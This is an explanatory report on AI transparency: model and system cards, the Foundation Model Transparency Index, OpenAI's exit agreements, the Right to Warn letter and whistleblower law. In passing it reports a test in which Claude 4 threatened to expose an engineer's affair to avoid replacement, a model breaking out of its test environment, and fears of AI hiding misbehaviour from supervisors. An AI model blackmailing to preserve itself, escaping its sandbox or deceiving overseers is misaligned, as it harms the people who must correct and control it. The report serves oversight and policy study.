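People who can't test an AI model have to rely on what its developer publishes about it. Leading developers now publish a system card with each major release, describing the model's tests, limits and risks. Much of the evidence that AI safety advocates want appears there, including tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. But the format descends from two 2018 papers by AI ethics researchers, written mainly with discrimination in mind.

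### Datasheets and model cards

In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no equivalent, even though a flaw in a dataset can spread to every model trained on it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that dataset creators answer a long list of questions, in seven groups, about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it.

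Several questions cover whether people knew their data was being collected, whether they consented, and whether they could later withdraw consent. Others cover who collected the data and how much crowdworkers were paid. Gebru and her co-authors tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them among the others.

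Mitchell, Wu and colleagues did the same for finished models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Gebru co-wrote this paper too, as did Deb Raji, who later signed the safe harbor letter. Raji was the only author who did not work at Google. The paper's model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections: basic details of the model, intended uses, factors that might affect its performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

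The most distinctive demand is that developers report results separately for different groups, for example by age, sex or skin type, and for combinations of groups. Mitchell and her co-authors explained the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges concluded that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired women and hired Black people, but the women it hired were white and the Black people were men.

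One of the paper's two sample cards covers software that detects smiles in photographs. When the software labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of men's smiles than women's, and a single accuracy figure would not have shown either difference.

The proposal left companies much discretion. A developer with proprietary training data could give only basic facts about it, such as how fully it covered different groups, and no developer had to reveal secret training methods. Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer, and doubted that any standard would soon prevent misleading cards. They also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing.

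Both forms spread, and by January 2020 Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying out datasheets internally. According to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), each paper had been cited more than 2,000 times, and Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, had adopted model cards. The effect of the cards is less clear. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which analyzed 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on model downloads. Mitchell and her co-authors had hoped that people harmed by a model would use its card to seek a remedy, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards suit engineers and regulators better than the people models affect.

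### From model cards to system cards

The ethical considerations section of a model card gave developers a natural place for safety information, since it was not limited to discrimination. Its suggested questions included whether the model could affect anyone's health or safety, what harms its use might cause, and how likely and how large those harms were.

OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 went much further, describing how OpenAI had let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. The group's evaluation team later became the non-profit METR. Later cards added tests for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 described a test in which the model, placed in a fictional scenario, threatened to expose an engineer's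 affair to avoid being replaced.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4 also lacks some of the items in the original proposals. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored everything Anthropic had published about the model, including the model card. They found no adequate account of the training data's size, languages or subjects. The 2018 model card proposal called for at least an outline of the training data, and datasheets called for much more. Anthropic's explanation was that the information was proprietary, which it gave for 27 of the 100 items they checked.

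Reporting results for different groups of people, which was central to the original model card, has not become standard either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on "responsible AI" benchmarks, and that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness over time. Even a developer that does report such results may not break them down by group, as Mitchell and her co-authors wanted. IBM, for instance, gave its Granite model a score of 0.85 for avoiding discriminatory output, but readers cannot tell from that figure which groups the remaining failures affect.

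System cards can also become less informative from one model to the next. In GPT-4's card, OpenAI explained how human reviewers and automated filters caught people misusing the model, and when it would warn, suspend or ban them. In the card for its 2025 model o3, OpenAI said little more on the subject than that the model could refuse to generate an image if a prompt might break the rules.

### How the index works

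No law or common standard governed what went into a model card or system card, so companies were hard to compare. In October 2023 Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang of Stanford University, with colleagues from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index to make comparison possible. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other products can run on. Several people, including Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and Sayash Kapoor, co-wrote both the index and the safe harbor paper.

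The index consists of 100 questions, or indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition they fell into three groups:

- **Inputs (34 indicators).** These cover training data, the people who produce it, computing power, energy and cost. One asks how the developer pays data workers, where they live and what protections they have.
- **The model (30).** These cover its design, abilities, risks and safeguards, and how the developer releases it. One asks whether the developer tested for risks before release and published the results at the time.
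- **Use (36).** These cover who uses the model and for what, and how the developer enforces its rules. Two of them concern a safe harbor for outside researchers and a policy on protecting whistleblowers.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers points for disclosing their practices, even when those practices are bad. A developer that reports paying data workers badly and giving them no protection still gets the point.

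The researchers first ask each company for a report that answers every question. If an important company refuses, the researchers compile one from public sources. Two researchers then score each answer independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89 percent of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company can then contest its score. In 2025, corrections and clarifications at this stage raised scores by nearly ten points on average.

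People from both camps had some part in the 2025 edition. The advisory board included Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team. Stephen Casper, the alignment researcher who had commented on the safe harbor paper, reviewed the indicators. Reviewing a list of questions is a small contribution, but the list is a good example of a procedural demand because it includes questions about both data workers' pay and the level of risk at which a developer would refuse to release a model.

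### Why the average rose and fell

The average score on the index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. The 2023 edition covered ten companies, with scores from 12 to 54. The 2024 edition covered 14 companies, and the highest score was 85. The 2025 edition covered 13 companies and had the widest range, from 14 for Midjourney and xAI to 95 for IBM.

A change of method produced much of the rise in scores in 2024. In the first year, the researchers relied on what companies had already made public. In the second, the companies wrote their own reports and, on average, each disclosed new information on about 17 indicators. Some of these disclosures revealed little. Several companies, for example, earned points on data labour by stating that they did not use any.

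The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed the questions, the companies and the source of many of the answers. They wrote 55 new indicators and left only nine unchanged. They also raised the standard for earning points. A developer could previously earn a point by saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The four companies that joined the index that year all scored below the average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) recorded that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent. The researchers had to compile six reports themselves, and these scored about half as high as the companies' own.

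Nine companies appeared in both editions. Their average score fell by about six points, compared with 17 for the index as a whole, but the changes varied widely from company to company. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The other four lost fewer than ten each.

Still, stricter questions do not explain all of the decline. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but would not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy use and carbon emissions of its training. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Among the six companies included in every edition, Meta fell from first place in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. So some important developers did become more secretive, but the headline figure exaggerates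 the change across the industry.

### Data and labour compared with risk testing

The ethics researchers' original questions mostly concerned data and the people who supply it, while safety advocates care more about tests for dangerous abilities. The 2025 scores make it possible to compare how much companies disclosed about each. This table gives the share of available points that they earned:

| Subject | Average of 13 companies | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | IBM |
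|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of data, including labour | 31% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Size and contents of data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Computing power and energy | 26% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 100% |
| Risks and risk tests | 32% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Safeguards in the model | 37% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 80% |

Across the industry, companies were roughly as secretive about risks as about where their data came from. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, explained a good deal about risks and safeguards but very little about what went into their models. Their system cards are among those safety advocates most want to read. For ethics advocates interested in data workers' pay, OpenAI disclosed almost nothing.

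Wan and colleagues suggest reasons for the secrecy about inputs. Authors and publishers are suing developers for using their work, so a list of sources could become evidence. Developers also treat their computing power as a competitive advantage. Google argued that precise figures, combined with other details, could help rivals or attackers reconstruct its methods. Disclosure is still possible, since IBM answered every question about inputs. But IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, so it probably had less to lose by describing the model than a company that had spent far more.

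Only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Of these, only IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model trained on a test question may reproduce the answer and so look more capable than it is. By contrast, 12 of the 13 published tests of what their models could do. Those results are useful in advertising, while results about risk might help someone sue.

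Ethics advocates have reason to want figures on computing power because of its environmental impact, and safety advocates because they want regulators to track the largest facilities. In 2025 only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they had used to train their models. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026) and two colleagues at Our World in Data argue that companies should have to publish the figure, since they already record it and without it nobody can understand what drives progress in AI.

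### Who can act on the information?

A company could earn 100 points on the index and still treat its data workers badly if nobody who reads its disclosures has the power to respond. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) raise a friendly version of this objection in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope advises it. They want companies to decide whom each disclosure is for and which decisions it should inform. As an example of a useful disclosure, they cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on people who had misused its models, including the operators of a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Governments, security teams and other AI developers can use such a report to find and stop similar schemes.

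Wan and colleagues do not claim that disclosure is enough. They call transparency an "instrumental good", meaning that it is valuable for what it helps people achieve, and they expect policymakers, journalists, customers and investors to use it. The index has certainly led companies to disclose more. Some described how they protect their models from theft only because the researchers asked. This is evidence that pressure produces disclosure, but the objection is about what happens after companies disclose.

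Their findings about customers partly support the objection. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business has more use for the information because it takes on the model's risks when it builds a product with the model. A business can also choose another supplier. A data worker, or a job applicant whom the finished product rejects, has no such bargaining power and needs a regulator or a court to act on what the company discloses.

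Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve transparency on several subjects, including training data, and they think governments may have to intervene. California and New York have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. The researchers matched their 2025 questions on data to the official template for the summary, and they expect the law to raise scores. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) pointed out that secrecy about training data makes it hard to tell which copyrighted works a developer has used. A publisher that suspects its books were used could take the summary to a lawyer.

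## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Employees of AI companies know much more than the companies choose or are required to publish. In the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff speak openly about the risks they saw. Google employees had made a similar demand three years earlier, after the two leaders of the company's AI ethics team lost their jobs.

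### Two departures from Google

At the end of November 2020, Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on rules to protect ethical AI researchers, "similar to whistleblower protection". Two days later she no longer worked at Google, according to The Dissenter's *Google Employees Demand Whistleblower Protections After Retaliation Against AI Researchers*.

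The dispute concerned "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which the pause letter would later cite. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper from a conference or remove her name and those of other Google researchers, and she refused to do either without a fuller explanation. She had also sent colleagues an email questioning the company's commitment to diversity. Google said that she resigned. Brown, in *Ex-Google researcher*, records Gebru saying that Google fired her. Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*, reported that more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, signed a letter supporting her within days. The total later reached about 7,000.

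Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, after locking her out of her work account for five weeks. The Dissenter called the firing retaliation and reported that she had given Google's public relations department a document questioning the company's account of Gebru's departure.

On 8 March a group of employees called Google Walkout for Real Change asked Congress and state legislatures to strengthen whistleblower protection for researchers and other technology workers, calling the existing law "wholly insufficient". They also wanted academic conferences to reject papers that company lawyers had edited, and to refuse sponsorship from companies that retaliate against ethics researchers. The conference that published the Stochastic Parrots paper had already suspended Google's sponsorship.

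The idea had support well outside AI ethics. As VentureBeat noted, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had just recommended protecting workers who raise concerns about "irresponsible AI development". The commission mainly wanted to keep America ahead of its rivals, which made it an unlikely ally for Gebru, but a procedural demand can attract support from groups with different goals.

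Whistleblower law at the time would probably have done little for Gebru, because her paper dealt with the environmental impact of large language models and the biases hidden in them, and building a model with both problems was legal. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Timnit Gebru, Google, and institutional discrimination in AI* (2021) described American protection in her circumstances as limited. Sonia Katyal, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who had studied the subject before the dispute, told VentureBeat that companies could hire the most talented researchers and then muzzle them.

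Speaking at a conference later in 2021, Gebru asked for stronger anti-discrimination and labour laws as well as whistleblower protection. She thought the three were connected. People from marginalised groups are often the first to see how a system could hurt people like them, so a company that drives them out also loses their warnings. Labour law matters because workers acting together are harder to punish than one researcher.

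### California's Silenced No More Act

California dealt with part of the problem by passing the Silenced No More Act. Ifeoma Ozoma, a former Pinterest employee, helped draft it, and two groups that represent workers, the California Employment Lawyers Association and Equal Rights Advocates, sponsored it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 7 October 2021, and it covers most agreements made from the start of 2022, according to Payne & Fears' *California Enacts the "Silenced No More Act"* (2021).

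Earlier California law had stopped companies from using settlements to hide sexual harassment and sex discrimination. The new Act extended this to all harassment and discrimination, including on grounds of race, religion or disability, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. It also restricted the agreements people sign when they leave a job. Loeb & Loeb's *California Law Expands Restriction on Employers’ Use of Nondisclosure, Nondisparagement Provisions* (2021) explains that a company can no longer use a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise it, to stop a former employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace.

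The Act covers only "unlawful" conduct. Someone who leaves a Californian AI company can describe racial harassment there, even if her exit agreement forbids it. But the Act does not protect her if she says that the company rushed the testing of a new model, unless the rush broke a law. The Act had been in force for more than two years when the public learned what OpenAI, a San Francisco company, was asking its departing staff to sign.

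### OpenAI's exit terms

On 17 May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit agreement in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced. The agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it after signing, could lose all their vested equity.

Vested equity is a share in the company that an employee has already earned. Start-ups often pay modest starting salaries and make up the difference in equity that vests gradually. Taking back vested equity is therefore closer to reclaiming past wages than to withholding a bonus. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat "egregious and unusual" in a comment to Vox, which Business Insider repeated.

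The secrecy clause made the arrangement more effective because outsiders could not tell whether a researcher who left silently was content with the company's safety work or had signed away the right to complain.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, about 85 percent of his family's wealth. He told the *Washington Post* that he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly", especially in pursuing AI that matches human abilities (Verma and Tiku, *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*).

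Sam Altman apologised the day after the Vox story. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that he was embarrassed to find such a provision in the exit papers. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a post in which he wrote that he "did not know this was happening".

Vox then published leaked documents that made this hard to believe. The incorporation papers of the holding company that managed the equity gave OpenAI sweeping power over it and bore Altman's signature, dated 10 April 2023. Other senior executives had also signed documents containing the threat, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Altman may not have known about the threat, since executives sign long documents without reading every clause, but the papers show that it was a formal term of the company's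 equity and not just something added unnoticed to the exit papers.

OpenAI retreated within days. It told former employees that it had not cancelled their equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and a week of press coverage achieved this without a court case or a new law. This is an encouraging example of what publicity can do, but it depended on his willingness to lose most of what he owned.

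### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers thought the company's agreements were illegal as well as unfair. They complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets and has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. In a letter of 1 July 2024, they asked its chair, Gary Gensler, to enforce those rules aggressively, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

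They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses contained no exception for reports to the SEC, as Whistleblower Network News explained, and that the company had made employees waive their right to whistleblower compensation under federal law, as NDTV reported. The SEC pays rewards to people whose information leads to large penalties, so the waiver would have removed a financial incentive to come forward.

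Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had campaigned against restrictive secrecy agreements for over a decade. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) requested copies of any revised agreements and asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. Employees who must ask their employer before speaking to a regulator lose most of the protection that reporting in secret would give them. The following year Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

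### What the letter's signatories asked for

The complaint relied on laws that already existed. The open letter was about dangers that existing law did not reach. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published it on 4 June, between OpenAI's retreat and the letter to the SEC. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
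2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risks to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism. Employees may raise concerns with any of those bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

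The promise about agreements would have ended OpenAI's exit terms, which the company had by then said it would drop. The promise about confidential information goes furthest, though the signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily. In their view, employees should be free to go to the public until their company has an adequate anonymous channel, which they should then use first.

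Suppose an engineer learns that her company has released a model without finishing the tests it promised. If the company has a channel that reaches a regulator and an outside expert, she reports this there and waits. If nobody acts, she may publish what the public needs to know, leaving out details that would help someone steal or misuse the model. If the company has no such channel, she may publish straight away. This gives managers who don't want employees going to the press a reason to build a channel that works.

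Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI. The five who gave their names, Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, had all left. The other six were anonymous, and four of them still worked there. The remaining two signatories came from Google DeepMind. Ramana Kumar had left, while Neel Nanda, formerly at Anthropic, still worked there and was the only current employee to sign by name. All four current OpenAI employees withheld their names, which suggests they feared retaliation but does not show whether the fear was justified.

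Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. All three are computer scientists who had warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the endorsements came from the safety camp. But the signatories wrote about more than extinction, listing the entrenchment of existing inequalities first, then manipulation and misinformation, then loss of control. They also acknowledged that others had faced and spoken about the same problems before them.

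The "Right to Warn" letter's principles are procedural, since they refer to "risk-related" concerns without specifying which risks count. They protect current and former employees but leave out contractors, who do much of the labour that concerns ethics advocates, such as labelling training data.

### Dangerous conduct that breaks no law

Most American whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct. This works fairly well in banking, where the rules are detailed and an employee who sees something alarming can usually point to a rule it violates. AI had few such rules in 2024. No statute required a company to run a safety test, even when skipping it might be reckless.

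The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and the existing ones fit AI badly. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, but only when government employees make them. Employees of private companies have protections tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against shareholders. Most states likewise protect only reports of legal violations, although Sayidali and colleagues note that New York is an exception.

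Sayidali and colleagues give the recent example of an OpenAI model that exploited an unknown flaw during a cybersecurity test, broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. They think it is unclear whether any current law would have protected an employee from dismissal if that person had seen this coming and warned a government body.

This gap in whistleblower protection affects both safety and ethics advocates, and Gebru, an ethics researcher, ran into it first. Her criticisms of language models have little in common with Kokotajlo's fears about human-level AI, but neither concerned a crime.

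Legislators could close the gap by protecting reports of serious danger as well as reports of crime, as Grassley's bill would. Or they could outlaw more kinds of dangerous conduct, so that ordinary whistleblower law would cover reports of it, but that would restart the argument over which risks matter most. Protecting the speaker is easier to agree on, though someone still has to judge whether a feared danger is "substantial and specific", and a warning about losing control of a future system may not meet that standard.

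### How the ethics side responded

Journalists quickly noticed the resemblance between the Google and OpenAI cases. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern in which a technology company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, loses interest, and breaks up the team when its members complain. It cited Gebru's team at Google and Frances Haugen, who exposed internal research at Facebook, as earlier examples.

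Mitchell, from the ethics side, had a chance to respond publicly three months after the letter appeared, when she testified before a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 17 September 2024. The other witnesses were Saunders; Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023; and David Evan Harris, who had worked on elections and responsible AI at Meta. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the hearing and had already drafted a framework for AI legislation.

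Blumenthal asked the witnesses to say more about whistleblowers (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Saunders described the exit agreement he encountered when he resigned from OpenAI that February. He wanted protection for people who report a suspected harm to society, whether or not it breaks a law. Mitchell agreed. She had tried to teach herself when an employee may speak out and when doing so breaks a confidentiality agreement, and had found no one to ask. She said a potential whistleblower is alone against a rich company whose lawyers are waiting for one wrong move. Toner added that, with so few rules for the technology, an employee had to guess whether a concern was financial enough to interest the SEC.

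Other testimony shows how little the law covered. Toner recalled that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve the release of products using OpenAI's models. Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. The companies had created this procedure themselves, so an employee who reported the breach would have had no obvious law to cite.

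Mitchell also endorsed a complaint by Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI before resigning that May. Leike had written that the company was not on course to solve its safety problems. Mitchell said this matched the experience of ethics staff at large technology companies. Managers like to tell senators that such teams exist, she said, but usually exclude them from decisions about how to build the technology.

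### Comparing the witnesses' requests

In written testimony, Saunders (2024) predicted that the witnesses could find common ground despite their different concerns, and attached the Right to Warn letter as an appendix. Toner's written testimony (2024) similarly argued for measures that would help with both present and future problems. Mitchell's (2024) has the longest list of requests. The table compares the three.

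| | Toner | Saunders | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | AI as capable as people, or more so, that nobody can control | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control | Discrimination, misuse of data and other foreseeable harm |
| Whistleblowers | Clear legal channels for safety concerns that existing law does not cover | A contact point in government, and protection that does not depend on a crime | A government-supported body to receive reports, help for workers and stronger protection |
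| Outside checks | Compulsory audits for some systems, with federally licensed auditors | Independent tests before and after release | Audits, behind closed doors where necessary |
| Disclosure | Training data, tests, risk management, internal use and incidents | Test results and compulsory transparency | Data, models and foreseeable harms, with results for different groups |
| Other requests | Clearer liability and more technical staff in government | An independent oversight body | Payment and credit for creators, and remedies for people AI harms |

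Toner and Zachary Arnold had proposed six policies in an article a month before her testimony, but whistleblower protection was not among them. Her testimony, which cited the article, also listed six measures. It added whistleblower protection and moved incident reporting under disclosure.

The differences are mostly in the last row and in what each witness wanted companies to disclose. Saunders's statement did not mention paying artists or testing for racial bias, and Mitchell did not ask for special rules on human-level AI. Their requests about whistleblowers, though, could go into one bill almost unchanged. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, by a researcher who attended the hearing, put whistleblower protection first among the recurring recommendations.

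Mitchell wrote that people disagree about whether present harms or existential risk should come first, but that "the solutions are largely the same". Her explanation for the large overlap was that a model's behaviour depends on its training data. A model that has seen images of children can probably produce them, and one that activates weapons while lying about it has most likely learned from similar material. If researchers test carefully how data shapes behaviour, they can predict both kinds of harm.

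Safety advocates would accept only part of this. Saunders feared systems that could find new ways to manipulate the people supervising them, or hide their misbehaviour until after release. Such a system might do things that nobody could have predicted from its data. So Mitchell and Saunders agreed on what companies should have to do but held quite different views of how AI goes wrong, much as Stix and Maas would have expected.

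The hearing is only modest evidence of an alliance, because the senators chose the witnesses, who did not have to organise anything together. Still, Mitchell supported Leike and backed Saunders on whistleblowing without being obliged to, which is a small step towards defending people on the other side.

### OpenAI's reply and the case for confidentiality

In response to the Right to Warn letter, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that the company already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" for employees and a new Safety and Security Committee led by board members and safety leaders.

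Neither the hotline nor the committee was quite what the signatories had asked for. They wanted a channel that reached regulators and an independent organisation, but the hotline belonged to the company. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reports that the committee initially consisted of Altman, three other directors and five executives. An employee worried about one of Altman's decisions would have had little reason to consider the committee independent.

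Platformer objected that the whistleblowers had revealed very little. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Readers who already feared advanced AI would find the letter reassuring, and sceptics would see another warning without evidence. The signatories could fairly reply that their confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving the evidence, but that reply is impossible to check, and someone with nothing to reveal could say the same.

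Companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A competitor could copy an unpublished training method, and a detailed account of how a model can help make a weapon might serve as instructions. Saunders himself gave a reason for tight security when he testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. An employee who decides alone that "other processes have failed" may also be wrong, and no one can make published information secret again.

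These reasons justify non-disclosure agreements but do little to justify non-disparagement agreements, which protect reputations rather than information. A former employee can say that she no longer trusts a company's leaders without revealing any technical information. Keeping the exit agreement itself secret is even harder to defend, since a competitor gains nothing from learning that it exists.

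Toner and Mitchell both suggested that outsiders could confidentially inspect information that does need protection. Toner described independent auditors as a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency, in which the company shows its records to vetted partners who check whether it is telling the truth. Mitchell proposed much the same, with auditors bound by confidentiality agreements, as in finance. Such audits would reduce the need for leaks but would not replace whistleblowers, because auditors may never learn about a problem unless an employee tells them where to look.

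### Company promises in 2026

OpenAI's hotline and its promise about exit agreements were both voluntary. A former employee could try to enforce the promise in court, but it does not bind other developers and does little for current OpenAI employees who speak up.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers who report certain dangers. Sayidali and colleagues object that the law covers only catastrophic dangers, defined as those involving more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Federal protection written for AI employees was still a proposal when they published their article in August.

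Proving retaliation remains difficult under any policy. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. The same question of motive arose when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that October.

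Most American employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. A company that wants to punish a whistleblower can therefore wait a little and cite another reason, or none. Mitchell had described this problem in her testimony and concluded that existing protections were, as far as she could tell, "virtually meaningless". A written ban on retaliation changes this only if someone outside the company can demand the records of a dismissal and reverse the decision.

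## The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would allow the Department of Labor and the federal courts to reinstate workers fired for reporting a danger from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade legislators that existing law left a gap. *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill*, in Whistleblower Network News, pointed out that AI workers had no whistleblower law written for their industry, unlike people who report safety problems in nuclear power or aviation.

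The bill had not become law by early December 2026, though legislators had put similar protections into two larger proposals.

### What a worker may report

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies beyond AI companies, because an "employer" is anyone engaged in commerce who pays one of these people for work. Both OpenAI and a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications would have to obey it. The definition of AI is also broad, though it excludes common commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor or a map navigation system.

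A worker may report either an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a security lapse that could let someone acquire, by theft or other means, an AI system at or beyond the current state of the art. The theft of OpenAI's models that William Saunders described to the Senate would have depended on such a lapse. The bill's definition does not cover a user tricking a chatbot into planning a cyberattack, because the user has not acquired the model.

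An AI violation can be either of two things:

- any violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI;
- any "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The danger clause covers conduct that breaks no law, and the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill, considers it especially important for that reason.

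The bill protects workers who "reasonably believe" that what they report is a vulnerability or a violation, even if they turn out to be wrong. For example, if an engineer warned that outsiders could copy a model, and an investigator then found a safeguard the engineer had not known about, her employer still could not punish her for the warning.

The bill protects a whistleblower who reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Within the company, she may tell her supervisor or a colleague who she reasonably believes can investigate or stop the problem. She may also testify or help with an official investigation. The bill does not protect her if she tells a journalist, even after every other channel has failed, although the "Right to Warn" signatories had wanted that protection.

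One argument for this limit is that regulators and congressional committees can examine a trade secret without publishing it. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* praises the bill for safeguarding employers' legitimate interests and for protecting more workers and more kinds of disclosure than California's law. But if a regulator ignored an employee's warning, the employee would have no further protected step to take.

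### What happens after a dismissal

A worker who suffers retaliation first files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The worker must show that their report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, which is easier than showing that it was the main reason. If the Secretary has not made a final decision after 180 days, and the delay is not due to the worker's bad faith, the worker can sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury trial.

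If she wins, she gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs. An engineer on $200,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $600,000 before interest and damages. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a clause-by-clause analysis, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) read the time limit for suing as six years from the retaliation or three years from the discovery of the key facts, whichever is later, up to a maximum of ten years.

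Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, whether a worker signed it on joining or leaving, and an employer could not require her to go through arbitration, a private alternative to court, before seeking relief. Former OpenAI employees who had signed the company's exit agreement could therefore have reported a danger to Congress and been protected. They would still have had no right under the bill to criticise the company in a newspaper, so it would have weakened OpenAI's non-disparagement clause without abolishing it.

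### A dangerous model and a discriminatory one

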